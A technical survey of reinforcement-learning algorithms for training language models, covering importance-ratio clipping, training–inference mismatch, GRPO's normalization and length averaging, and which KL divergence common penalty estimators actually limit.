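The average of |ρ_t − 1| over tokens drawn from μ is twice the total variation distance. Qi, Zhou and colleagues therefore interpret clipping as a limit on a single-token estimate of that distance, and they show that the estimate depends heavily on how likely the token was. When a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and clipping removes the gradient, although only 1% of the probability has moved. When it falls from 0.99 to 0.80, 19% of the probability has moved, but the ratio is about 0.81, which is within the clipping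 range.

Their alternative, divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), limits the estimated distance instead of the ratio. In its simplest form, it drops a token's gradient when the token's probability has already changed by more than a fixed amount and the update would move the policy further away. In their experiments, DPPO was more stable and learned faster than GRPO with ordinary clipping. Most of these experiments rewarded correct mathematics answers, but DPPO also reached higher rewards in two runs with a learned reward model and general preference data.

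A small fraction of updates can make training collapse. In a further experiment, Qi, Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without clipping, and training collapsed. It became stable when they blocked only the updates, at most 0.5% of the total, in which a token from a worse-than-average response had already lost more than 0.5 in probability.

### GSPO and the length-normalized ratio

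Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), which the Qwen team introduced in 2025, clips whole responses instead of tokens. The full importance ratio of a long response would often fall outside any reasonable range, so GSPO uses

s(y) = (π(y)/π_old(y))^(1/T),

where π_old is the policy before the current round of updates. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the importance ratio is about 21,000, but s(y) is 1.01. All tokens of a response share one weight and one clipping decision, yet that weight is not the one that importance sampling requires.

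Without clipping, a response contributes

A · s(y) · (1/T) · ∇log π(y)

to the GSPO gradient. When π equals π_old, s(y) is 1, but the factor 1/T remains, so GSPO applies the same length averaging as GRPO and does not match the policy gradient even at the starting point. The geometric mean also responds weakly to isolated outliers. One token with a ratio of 0.001 among 999 tokens with a ratio of 1 lowers s(y) only to 0.993.

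### Stale samples

Zheng and colleagues split each token's importance ratio into two factors:

π(y_t)/μ(y_t) = (π(y_t)/π_old(y_t)) · (π_old(y_t)/μ(y_t)).

The first factor measures staleness, which is how much the policy has changed since it generated the response. The second compares two probabilities computed from the same parameters. π_old(y_t) comes from the training engine, the software that computes gradients, and μ(y_t) comes from the inference engine, the software that generates text. In exact arithmetic this factor would be 1, and its deviation from 1 is the training–inference mismatch.

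Developers accept staleness because it saves time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so adding computers cannot make a long response finish sooner. Developers therefore generate a large batch of responses at once and split it into smaller batches for successive updates. By the time they use the last batch, the policy has already changed several times. Asynchronous systems generate text while training continues, so different parts of the same response may come from different versions of the model.

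In *Router Drift Control*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of staleness by generating 2,048 responses at a time and using them for 1, 4 or 16 updates. With uncorrected GRPO, the best accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, was 77.7% with 1 update, 62.2% with 4 and 53.4% with 16. On logic puzzles, the corresponding figures were 61.2%, 46.3% and 61.1%. More updates per batch also mean more learning from the same responses, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of staleness alone.

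### Two engines, two policies

The training and inference engines add the same numbers in different orders, so rounding can give them different results. The effect is larger in mixture-of-experts models, where a component called a router sends each token through a few of many blocks called experts. If the router scores two experts almost equally, a rounding difference can change which one it selects.

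Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared the log-odds that the training and inference engines assigned to each sampled token, using about 12 million tokens for each of two models. A difference of 1 in log-odds turns a probability of 50% into 73%. In Qwen1.5-14B, an ordinary dense model, the engines differed by more than 1 on 0.028% of tokens, and the largest difference was 2.1. In a related mixture-of-experts model, they differed by more than 1 on 1.13% of tokens, and the largest difference was 19.4.

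The most likely token can even differ between the training and inference engines. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers". For the same text and parameters, the training engine ranked a colon and a line break above "that".

The paper also tests whether such differences matter, using VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit. Two runs, differing only in the inference engine, trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters on mathematics by plain policy gradient. Each run made one update per batch, so no sample was stale. With vLLM, a widely used inference engine, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and the score on AIME problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067.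 With VeXact, the training reward reached 0.753 and the AIME score reached 0.534.

Mismatch can do this by biasing the gradient. The responses come from μ instead of π, so ∇log π(y) no longer averages to zero. Suppose the training engine gives responses A and B a probability of 0.5 each, while the inference engine produces A 60% of the time. If the derivative of log π is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, and both responses get a reward of 1, the average gradient is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. It should be zero because neither response is better, so the mismatch alone would make training increase the probability of A.

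Correcting the gradient does not remove what *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls the deployment gap. A perfect correction maximizes the expected reward of responses from the training engine's policy, but users receive text from the inference engine. The parameters that are best for one engine may not be best for the other.

An update should raise the probabilities of tokens in better-than-average responses and lower those of tokens in worse ones. The VeXact paper reports that during the first ten steps of training a small model with vLLM, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction. With VeXact none did, even though tokens share parameters and an update for one can affect the probability of another.

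### The Qwen ablations and routing replay

Zheng and colleagues tested their analysis on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, using hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. They trained the model on 4,096 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They ran inference with 8-bit numbers and training with 16-bit ones to create a large mismatch between the two engines.

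With one update per batch, there is no staleness, so the token ratios correct only for the difference between the engines. The loss with these ratios was the most stable and reached the best scores. Without them, training soon collapsed and the variety of the model's output dropped sharply. Dividing each response's loss by the response's length kept training stable but lowered the scores. These results fit the first-order argument, because neither altered loss has the gradient it requires. The correction is still incomplete, because it adjusts the probability of each token given the text before it but not the probability of having reached that text.

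The other experiments concerned routing replay, which makes the training engine use recorded experts instead of choosing its own. In the R2 version, the training engine reuses, in later updates, the experts it selected with the old parameters. In R3, it uses the experts that the inference engine selected while generating the response. Both versions reduce the deviations caused by switching experts.

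Replay also changes the policy that training optimizes. The model that users run chooses its own experts, whereas the loss now concerns a model that must follow a recorded route. R2 leaves the first update on each batch unaffected, because the old and current parameters are still the same, but R3 changes the target from the start. In the ablations, the balance between this cost and the benefit depended on staleness:

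| Updates per batch | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | R3 reduced the mismatch but did not improve scores |
| 2 | R2 did better than R3 |
| 4 or 8 | R3 did better, and R2 could not keep training stable at high staleness |

With 2 or 4 updates per batch, training also collapsed early if the researchers left out either replay or clipping. Zheng and colleagues suggest that R3's benefit outweighs its distortion of the target only when samples are stale. The pattern supports this explanation, though no experiment measured the distortion directly.

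Jin and colleagues analyse the distortion mathematically. If the current router would select an expert missing from the recorded route, that expert receives no gradient from the token, and the router receives no signal about the choice. They propose letting the training engine choose its own experts and discarding the 8% of responses for which the two engines' use of experts differs most.

They combined this filter with token ratios capped at 2. With 16 updates per batch, accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems was 77.0%, compared with 70.6% for the capped ratios alone and 61.0% for R3. The R3 runs had no importance correction, and Zheng and colleagues had found that R3 fails quickly without it, so the gain over capped ratios alone is better evidence for the filter. In asynchronous training, that gain averaged 5.5 percentage points on two years of AIME problems. All these figures are the best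 scores at any point in training, so they are weak evidence about stability.

### Disagreement over remedies

Weighting each response by its full importance ratio removes the bias in principle, but the weights vary too much for this to be practical. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.02. Then 1,000 weighted responses of 4,000 tokens provide only as much information as about 200 equally weighted ones, and with 16,000 tokens they provide only as much as about 2. Practical methods therefore limit the weights. Truncated importance sampling (TIS), which Yao and colleagues introduced for this purpose in 2025, caps each token's ratio. Liu and colleagues responded the same year with a method that uses the whole response's ratio and discards the response if that ratio is too high.

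Qi, Liu and colleagues compared these methods on 1,460 mathematics problems that the starting model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound algorithm should approach 100% accuracy. In one software framework, uncorrected GRPO peaked at 73% and then collapsed. With capped token ratios, it peaked at 82% before collapsing. The method with whole-response ratios stayed stable but learned slowly and stopped at 95%.

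One proposed remedy is to change the number format. BF16, the standard training format, can represent very large and very small numbers but has only 7 bits for the digits after the leading one. FP16 has 10, so its rounding errors are about eight times smaller. After the switch to FP16, the mismatch over whole responses shrank by a factor of about 24, training accuracy reached 99%, and the choice of algorithm hardly mattered. FP16 covers a narrower range of numbers, which may cause difficulties in very large models.

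Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), however, report in *Beyond Precision* that training with FP16 collapsed much as it did with BF16. They argue that mismatch grows during training together with the noise in the gradient, so it is not a fixed property of the software. When they cut the learning rate to a tenth without changing the engines or the number format, the mismatch stayed small.

They therefore reduce the learning rate during training. In their runs, the average response suddenly lengthened from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000, well before training collapsed. Their schedule halves the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its initial value. Each interval is about 1.8 times the number of steps before the surge in length. The schedule stabilized training, but the factor of 1.8 comes from only two models of the same family. With a longer interval of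 250 steps, the smaller model still collapsed.

The evidence from VeXact and from learning rates is compatible. Mismatch can bias the updates, and biased updates can move the parameters to a region where the engines disagree more. Either removing the initial disagreement or taking smaller steps would interrupt this cycle. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the loss surface curves more sharply in these regions but leave the question open.

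Researchers also disagree about which probability ratio clipping should use. Zheng and colleagues use π/π_old, so that clipping limits only staleness. Qi, Zhou and colleagues found that training collapsed with this ratio, even when they used it in their own otherwise stable method. They recommend π/μ, which includes the mismatch. In the VeXact paper, GRPO with vLLM deteriorated with either ratio. Its training reward dropped to almost zero with π/π_old and to about 0.4 with π/μ, while VeXact kept it near 0.93.

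Studies disagree just as much about whether capping the token ratios helps. Qi, Zhou and colleagues report that caps made training collapse sooner, while Zhang and colleagues found that capped token ratios were the only form of importance correction that prevented a collapse in their main experiment. The VeXact paper came closest to its mismatch-free run when it combined capped token ratios with the rejection of whole responses in which the engines differed too much. The studies used different models, number formats and thresholds, so none settles the question.

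In September 2026, Yu and colleagues offered a partial explanation for the trouble with caps. They traced the mismatch to shifts in the logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities. If the shifts change a token's log-odds by e, and p is the probability that the training engine assigns to it, the ratio between the two engines' probabilities is

π_old(y_t)/μ(y_t) = p + (1 − p) · exp(e).

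In their measurements, the spread of e was nearly the same for likely and unlikely tokens. The factor 1 − p keeps the ratio close to 1 for a likely token, but the same shift can multiply an unlikely token's probability several times. A fixed cap therefore acts mainly on unlikely tokens, even though the engines differ no more on them than on likely ones.

Very large shifts occurred only in the mixture-of-experts model, partly because of routing. The engines selected different experts in an average of 3.7 of 24 layers at each position, and the shifts were larger where more layers differed. But even where the engines selected the same experts in every layer, the typical shift was three times that of the dense model. Yu and colleagues suggest that disagreements earlier in the text may carry over, but their data could not confirm this.

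Their correction, calibrated importance sampling (CIS), limits exp(e) instead of the ratio. This amounts to a cap of 1 + 2.3 · (1 − p), which is 3.07 for a token with probability 0.1 and 1.23 for one with probability 0.9. They compared it with other remedies by training three mixture-of-experts models on school mathematics problems. The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

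| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.9% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| No correction | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact token ratios | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Token ratios with a fixed cap (TIS) | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| Discarding tokens with extreme ratios (IcePop) | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| GSPO | 28.9% | 36.5% | 69.2% |
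| FP16 | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
| CIS | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

CIS had the highest average for all three models, but it led the next-best method by 0.4 to 0.7 points, and results for the same method often varied by as much between random seeds. The ranking of the other methods changed from model to model. For example, GSPO came second on the largest model, but training with it did not change accuracy on the smallest.

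## What do group normalization and length averaging make the optimizer maximize?

Whichever probability ratio a token-level loss uses, it multiplies the ratio by an advantage. PPO estimates advantages with a critic, a second network that learns to predict rewards. GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, has no critic, and Shen and colleagues credit it with reducing the memory that PPO-style training needs. For each prompt, the software samples G responses, scores them, and computes

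A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where mean(r) and std(r) are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token of response i gets the advantage A_i. The loss averages over the tokens within each response and then over the responses. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

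Subtracting the group mean doesn't change what training maximizes, even though the mean includes the response's own reward. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that r_i − mean(r) is exactly (G − 1)/G times the difference between r_i and the average of the other rewards. That average is a valid baseline, and the learning rate can absorb the constant factor. Dividing by the standard deviation and by response length does change what training maximizes.

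### The arcsine objective

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and let p be the policy's probability of answering a prompt correctly. In a large group, the standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)). Leaving aside length averaging, clipping and the KL penalty, the expected update for the prompt is then

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇[2 · arcsin(√p)].

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, and Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that GRPO maximizes the average of 2 · arcsin(√p) over prompts, where p is the probability of solving a prompt. The stated objective contains the average of p. GRPO weights the gradient of each prompt's p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 for a prompt solved half the time and about 10 for one solved 1% of the time, so the harder prompt gets about five times the weight.

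In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) gives the corresponding advantages as √((1 − p)/p) for a correct answer and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one. At p = 0.01 they are 9.9 and −0.1, so a rare correct answer has a large effect on the update.

Small groups weaken this effect. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is √7, or 2.6, however small p is. The exact formula that Davis and Recht derive for finite groups gives these weights for a prompt solved 1% of the time:

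| Group size | Groups without a correct answer | Weight relative to a prompt solved half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92% | 1.4 |
| 16 | 85% | 1.9 |
| 64 | 53% | 3.4 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 5.0 |

A group whose answers are all wrong or all correct produces no update, because every advantage is zero. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such groups. Replacing them with groups for other prompts leaves the relative weights unchanged, but resampling the same prompt until its answers differ raises the relative weight at eight samples from 1.4 to about 18.

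Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on a real problem set, Big-Math, using Llama-3.1-8B's success rates on about 216,000 problems. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would produce no update. If groups were very large, problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would supply 13.9% of the total gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the division raised their share less, from 14.3% to 17.0%.

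Davis and Recht point out that a sufficiently flexible policy can answer every prompt correctly, which maximizes both the average success rate and the average arcsine objective. They see no reason to prefer the arcsine to the success rate p itself. But the two objectives can favor different updates when raising the success rate on one prompt lowers it on another. Suppose an update would raise the success rate on one prompt from 1% to 5% and lower it on another from 50% to 40%. The average success rate would fall from 25.5% to 22.5%, but the arcsine objective would rise, as it would for any drop that left the second rate above about 38%.

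### The curvature defence

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that dividing by the standard deviation speeds up learning. Gradient ascent can take longer steps where the slope changes more slowly. For right-or-wrong rewards, they prove that the curvature for a prompt, meaning how quickly its slope changes, is at most a constant times the reward's standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), near the current policy. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore lengthens the steps where this bound on curvature is lower. The method's guaranteed convergence is faster than that of the plain policy gradient if the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4 (the maximum possible is 0.5).

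The proof assumes exact gradients, a single correct answer per prompt, and a simple policy that combines fixed features of each response. It also assumes that the gradients of different prompts are orthogonal, so that learning one prompt neither helps nor hurts another. Under that assumption, replacing p with its arcsine affects only the speed of learning, so the defence is strongest where the choice of objective matters least. Ge and colleagues found nearly orthogonal gradients in real training, but the overlap grew in the late stages.

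Ge and colleagues' experiments on mathematics problems modestly support dividing by each prompt's standard deviation. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this worked better than not dividing or using one standard deviation for all prompts. At 7 billion parameters, the three methods were statistically indistinguishable. Ge and colleagues also propose a variant, IS-GRPO, that selects prompts in proportion to their standard deviations. This offsets the division on average and keeps the expected update aligned with the gradient of the average success rate. IS-GRPO's guarantee doesn't require orthogonal gradients, and the variant still performed slightly better than the other methods at 7 billion parameters.

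### Dividing by length

Averaging over tokens divides a response's contribution to the gradient by its length. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.01 in a 100-token answer and −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. The division therefore penalizes long wrong answers less per token and favours short answers among correct ones.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified this bias and proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which removes the divisions by length and by standard deviation. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with each method. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer even when the reward had almost stopped improving. Dr. GRPO curbed this growth and made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter, without reducing accuracy. The experiment removed both divisions together,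 so it doesn't isolate the effect of length averaging.

Responses grew steadily longer during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, and many researchers took this as a sign that the model was developing skills such as self-correction. Liu and colleagues argue that the loss may account for part of the growth. They also found the division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although PPO's published objective doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division only rescales the loss.

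Later evidence is mostly consistent with this, but the size of the effect is uncertain. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that when Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with GRPO's averaging, its wrong answers were much longer than its correct ones. Harder problems may also call for longer answers, so this gap alone doesn't prove that the loss lengthens wrong answers. *R²PO* (2026) compared an early and a later stage of GRPO training on 100 school mathematics questions. The average wrong answer grew from 281 to 295 tokens, while the average correct answer stayed at 212. With so few questions, the difference could be due to chance.

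*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the bias as minor in GRPO, where the contributions of correct and wrong answers roughly balance. It reports a stronger effect in GSPO, where clipping discards many more tokens and correct answers dominate the gradient as a result. Responses then tend to get shorter. Dividing by length can therefore lengthen or shorten a model's answers, depending on whether wrong or correct answers dominate the update.

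Length averaging can even lower the success rate. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, gives an example with three possible responses, each with its own adjustable score:

| Response | Probability | (Reward − 0.9) / length | Expected change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 100 tokens | 10% | −0.009 | −0.0019 |
| Correct, 1 token | 10% | 0.1 | +0.0090 |
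| Correct, 100 tokens | 80% | 0.001 | −0.0071 |

The average reward is 0.9. Each response's score changes by its probability times the difference between its value in the third column and the average value, 0.0099. The one-token answer raises that average above the long correct answer's value, so the long correct answer's score falls. Because that answer is the most common response, its score falls the most, almost four times as far as the wrong answer's, and the wrong answer becomes more likely. Schwab studies methods that draw one response per prompt, but for a single prompt and a large group, GRPO's update differs from this one only by a constant factor.

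The reversal requires an extreme case. With these probabilities, the other two answers must each be at least 33 times as long as the short correct one. If all correct answers share one length and all wrong answers share another, a small enough step in the expected direction always raises the success rate, unless the gradient of the success rate is zero. In another simulation, length averaging lowered the reward at first but later achieved a higher reward than the unaveraged method.

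Schwab also proves that the length-averaged update is, in general, not the gradient of any function, so it doesn't exactly maximize any single quantity. Using the average reward weighted by inverse length as the baseline would restore an objective. The expected update would then increase that weighted average, in which a 100-token answer counts a hundredth as much as a one-token answer. In the example, the weighted average is 99.1%, while the true success rate is 90%.

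### Graded rewards

When a reward model gives graded scores, dividing by the group's standard deviation removes their scale. In a group of two, responses with rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as responses with rewards of 0 and 10. In larger groups, the relative spacing of the rewards still affects the advantages, but multiplying every reward by 1,000 does not. A prompt whose responses hardly differ in reward can therefore influence the model as much as one whose responses differ greatly. If the reward model's errors are larger than 0.01, the update from the responses scored 0.50 and 0.51 may be mostly noise.

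Software usually adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. This restores some of the scale, but only when the differences in reward are similar in size to the constant. The curvature defence doesn't apply to this case, since it assumes rewards of 0 and 1.

The loss of scale also changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. Doubling every reward, which amounts to halving β in the stated objective, has no effect in GRPO. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derive the policies at which training comes to rest, ignoring clipping. Let a(y) be the average advantage of response y in groups sampled from the policy itself. Every response that the policy still produces then satisfies

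π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − a(y)/β).

The stated objective's solution multiplies π_ref(y) by exp(r(y)/β) instead, up to the normalizing constant. The table below applies both formulas, with β = 0.1, to two responses, A and B, that the reference policy produces equally often.

| Rewards of A and B | Probability of B, stated objective | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.50 | 47.5% | 4.8% | 0.25% |
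| 1 and 0 | 0.0045% | 4.8% | 0.25% |
| 10 and 0 | practically 0 | 4.8% | 0.25% |

GRPO nearly eliminates B even when B is almost as good as A, but when B is far worse, GRPO leaves it more likely than the stated objective does. In groups of two, only the sign of the reward difference matters. Vojnovic and Yun note that the reward part of the objective is then the same as in Nash learning.

GRPO can also move the policy much further from π_ref than maximizing the stated objective would. Suppose π_ref produces A only once in a million responses, and the reward is 1 for A and 0 otherwise. With β = 0.1, maximizing the stated objective raises A's probability to 2.2%. GRPO settles at 90% with groups of two and at 99% with very large groups, although training can reach these levels only if it samples A.

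The reciprocal in the formula comes from GRPO's KL term, whose gradient is that of the forward divergence KL(π_ref‖π). The loss of scale comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, which in large groups has the same effect as multiplying β by that standard deviation. As the policy settles on one answer, the standard deviation shrinks and the effective KL penalty weakens.

Mroueh's analysis shows the effect of the division alone, because it keeps the penalty KL(π‖π_ref). Each round moves the policy to the optimum for the current advantages, and the next round recomputes them. With β = 1, rewards of 1 and 0, and a reference policy that succeeds half the time, the success rate rises to 88%, 96% and 99% in the first three rounds and then approaches 100%, whereas the stated objective is maximized at a success rate of 73%. According to Vojnovic and Yun, both removing the division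 and correcting the KL term would make GRPO's solution match the standard one.

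## Which KL divergence does the penalty actually limit?

GRPO's penalty acts like the forward divergence KL(π_ref‖π), although the number it adds to the loss accurately estimates the reverse divergence KL(π‖π_ref). This happens because training software differentiates the estimate, and an estimate with the right average value can have the wrong average derivative.

### Three estimators

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, described three ways to estimate the reverse divergence from responses drawn from π. With w = π_ref(y)/π(y), they are

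k1 = −log w, k2 = ½ · (log w)², k3 = w − 1 − log w.

The first, k1, is the log-ratio log(π/π_ref), whose average is the reverse divergence by definition. It is noisy because it is negative for many samples, even though the divergence is never negative. k2 is never negative, but its average is a different measure of distance that approximates the KL divergence only when the two policies are similar. k3 adds w − 1 to k1. The average of w over responses from π is the sum of π_ref over all responses, which is 1, so adding w − 1 leaves the average unchanged. It also cancels much of the noise, and k3 is never negative because log w is at most w − 1.

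Schulman measured the error of each estimator on pairs of normal distributions whose divergence is known. The table gives each estimator's bias and the standard deviation of its single-sample estimate, both divided by the true divergence.

| Estimator | Bias, true KL 0.005 | Standard deviation | Bias, true KL 0.5 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | 0.2% | 1.42 | 25% | 1.73 |
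| k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.70 |

k3 is the best of the three estimators for measuring a divergence. Problems began when developers put these estimates into a loss and differentiated them.

### A correct value with the wrong gradient

Suppose π_ref produces two responses, A and B, equally often, and training has raised the probability of A to 90%. As before, π(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)).

| | Value for A | Value for B | Average value | Average derivative with respect to θ |
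|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| k3 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Reverse KL, exact | – | – | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Forward KL, exact | – | – | 0.51 | 0.40 |

The derivatives for a sampled response are

∇k1 = ∇log π, ∇k2 = log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π, ∇k3 = (1 − w) · ∇log π.

The first averages to zero, so using k1 as a loss term adds noise but no penalty. The second averages to the gradient of the reverse divergence, even though k2 is a biased estimate of that divergence. In the third, the 1 contributes nothing on average, and multiplying by w turns an average over π into an average over π_ref. This leaves −∇log π averaged over responses from π_ref, which is the gradient of the forward divergence.

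Tang and Munos point out that the pull toward π_ref comes entirely from the term w − 1, which Schulman added only to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by 10 would leave the estimate's average unchanged but make the penalty ten times as strong. They suggest that losses of this kind affect the open-source projects TRL and Open Instruct, and they find one in the published pseudocode for GRPO.

The error has no visible effect when the policy is close to the reference. At π(A) = 51%, the forward and reverse gradients in the example are both 0.0100. At 99.9%, the reverse gradient is only 0.007, but the forward gradient is 0.499. The forward gradient is therefore largest when the policy has almost stopped producing something that π_ref often produces.

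### What the forward penalty leaves in place

Suppose training maximizes E[r] − β · KL(π_ref‖π). At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another must leave the objective unchanged, so r(y) + β · π_ref(y)/π(y) equals the same number λ for every response. Solving for the policy gives

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ is larger than every reward and makes the probabilities add up to one. With rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B and β = 0.1, λ is about 1.0525. The worse response keeps a probability of 4.75%, compared with 0.0045% at the optimum of the stated objective.

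This difference matters most for rare bad outputs. Suppose π_ref gives a harmful answer to a prompt 1% of the time, and the rewards and β are the same as before. Maximizing the stated objective reduces the probability of the harmful answer to about one in 2.2 million, while the forward penalty reduces it only to about one in 1,100. The forward formula divides a response's original probability by (λ − r)/β, which grows linearly with the gap in reward, whereas under the stated objective the probability falls exponentially with that gap. To make the harmful answer as rare under the forward penalty, developers would have to give it a reward of about −2,200. Lowering β to 0.001 instead would still leave its probability at one in 100,000.

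The forward penalty also gives less protection against responses that π_ref almost never produces. If such a response exploits a flaw in the reward model, it gets a high reward without being good. In the earlier example of a response that π_ref produces one time in a million, the forward penalty by itself allows π to produce it 90% of the time, compared with 2.2% under the stated objective. The reverse divergence limits such a response more because it is large when π often produces what π_ref almost never does.

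Tang and Munos checked the theory in a setting small enough to compute everything exactly, with 100 possible responses and random rewards. Training started from π_ref and estimated each gradient from 4, 16 or 64 samples. With the correct gradient, the policy approached π*, and came closer with more samples per update. With k3 differentiated as a loss, the policy's divergence from π* levelled off at a higher value and did not improve with more samples. Its divergence from the forward-KL optimum kept falling with more samples, so it was converging to that optimum instead of π*.

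Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001. The model stayed close to its starting point, and the k3 loss and the correct gradient achieved almost the same reward at each level of divergence. They expect a larger difference in long training runs that move further from π_ref. They also trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, so that the policies started far apart. The correct gradient steadily reduced the reverse divergence, while the k3 loss reduced it only a little.

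### How a token affects later ones

The reverse divergence over a multi-token response is the sum of the divergences between the two policies' next-token distributions at each position, averaged over responses sampled from π. Most training code estimates each position's divergence separately and differentiates it with the preceding tokens held fixed. This omits part of the gradient, because each token also affects the contexts at later positions.

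Suppose π and π_ref both begin an answer with "Yes" half the time and "No" half the time. After "No" they agree on the rest of the answer, but after "Yes" their continuations have a KL divergence of 2. The divergence for whole responses is then 1, and π could lower it by starting with "Yes" less often. If θ is π's log-odds of "Yes", the derivative of this divergence with respect to θ is 0.5. The first token's own KL term has a derivative of zero, because the two policies give that token the same probabilities.

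The corrected estimator charges each token for its own log-ratio and all later ones:

Σ_t (Σ_{s≥t} log(π(y_s)/π_ref(y_s))) · ∇log π(y_t).

The inner sum can omit earlier log-ratios because they are already fixed when token t is drawn and ∇log π(y_t) averages to zero. Without the later log-ratios, even k2 has the right gradient only for each position taken alone. With k3, each position contributes a forward divergence, although the contexts come from π. Tang and Munos note that the result is not part of the gradient of any known divergence between whole responses. In their imitation test, the gradient for whole responses reduced the divergence faster than the best token-level loss, and omitting the earlier log-ratios sped up the reduction further.

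### In the reward or in the loss

Developers can also subtract the estimate from the reward, where the software treats it as a fixed number and does not differentiate it. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained from human feedback, used this placement, while GRPO popularized putting the estimate directly in the loss. For any estimator k, the product rule gives

∇E[k] = E[k · ∇log π] + E[∇k].

Putting k in the reward produces the first term, and putting it in the loss produces the second. The second term is zero for k1, so putting k1 in the reward gives the complete gradient. If the software sums k1 over the whole response, the gradient includes each token's effect on later tokens.

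For k3, the first term is the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient. In the example with A at 90%, it is 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20, which has the wrong sign, so the penalty pushes the policy further from π_ref. This happens because k3 is 0.14 for A and 2.39 for B, so subtracting it from the reward punishes B, which is already too rare, much more than A. Putting k3 in both places restores the correct total.

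*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compared k1 and k3, each placed in either the reward or the loss. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, with fresh samples for every update. They used the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt as a baseline and did not divide by the standard deviation. The last column gives the average relative gain in accuracy over k3 in the loss, on two in-domain tests (mathematics) and three out-of-domain tests (college science).

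| Configuration | Average gradient of the penalty | Unbiased? | Training | Gain at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL of whole responses | Yes | Stable | Qwen: 6.21% in domain, 19.06% outside; Llama: 15.94% in domain, 3.65% outside |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | No | Unstable | – |
| k3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus token-level forward KL | No | Partial or complete collapse | – |
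| k3 in the loss | Token-level forward KL | No | Stable | (baseline) |

Shah and colleagues attribute the instability of k1 in the loss to noise, since its average gradient is zero. They also tested the prediction that using an estimator in both the reward and the loss is correct. At β = 0.1, k1 in the reward scored best on mathematics, and k3 in both the reward and the loss scored best outside mathematics. Both did better than k3 in the loss alone.

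These gains may come partly from a weaker penalty, so they do not show that the gradient's correctness improves accuracy. The comparison holds β fixed, but the same β can produce penalties of different strength, as the gradients of 0.20 and 0.40 in the example illustrate. Larger values of β lowered accuracy throughout the study, and in a further experiment on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, training with no penalty did best. Accuracy is also a poor measure of whether a model has approached π*.

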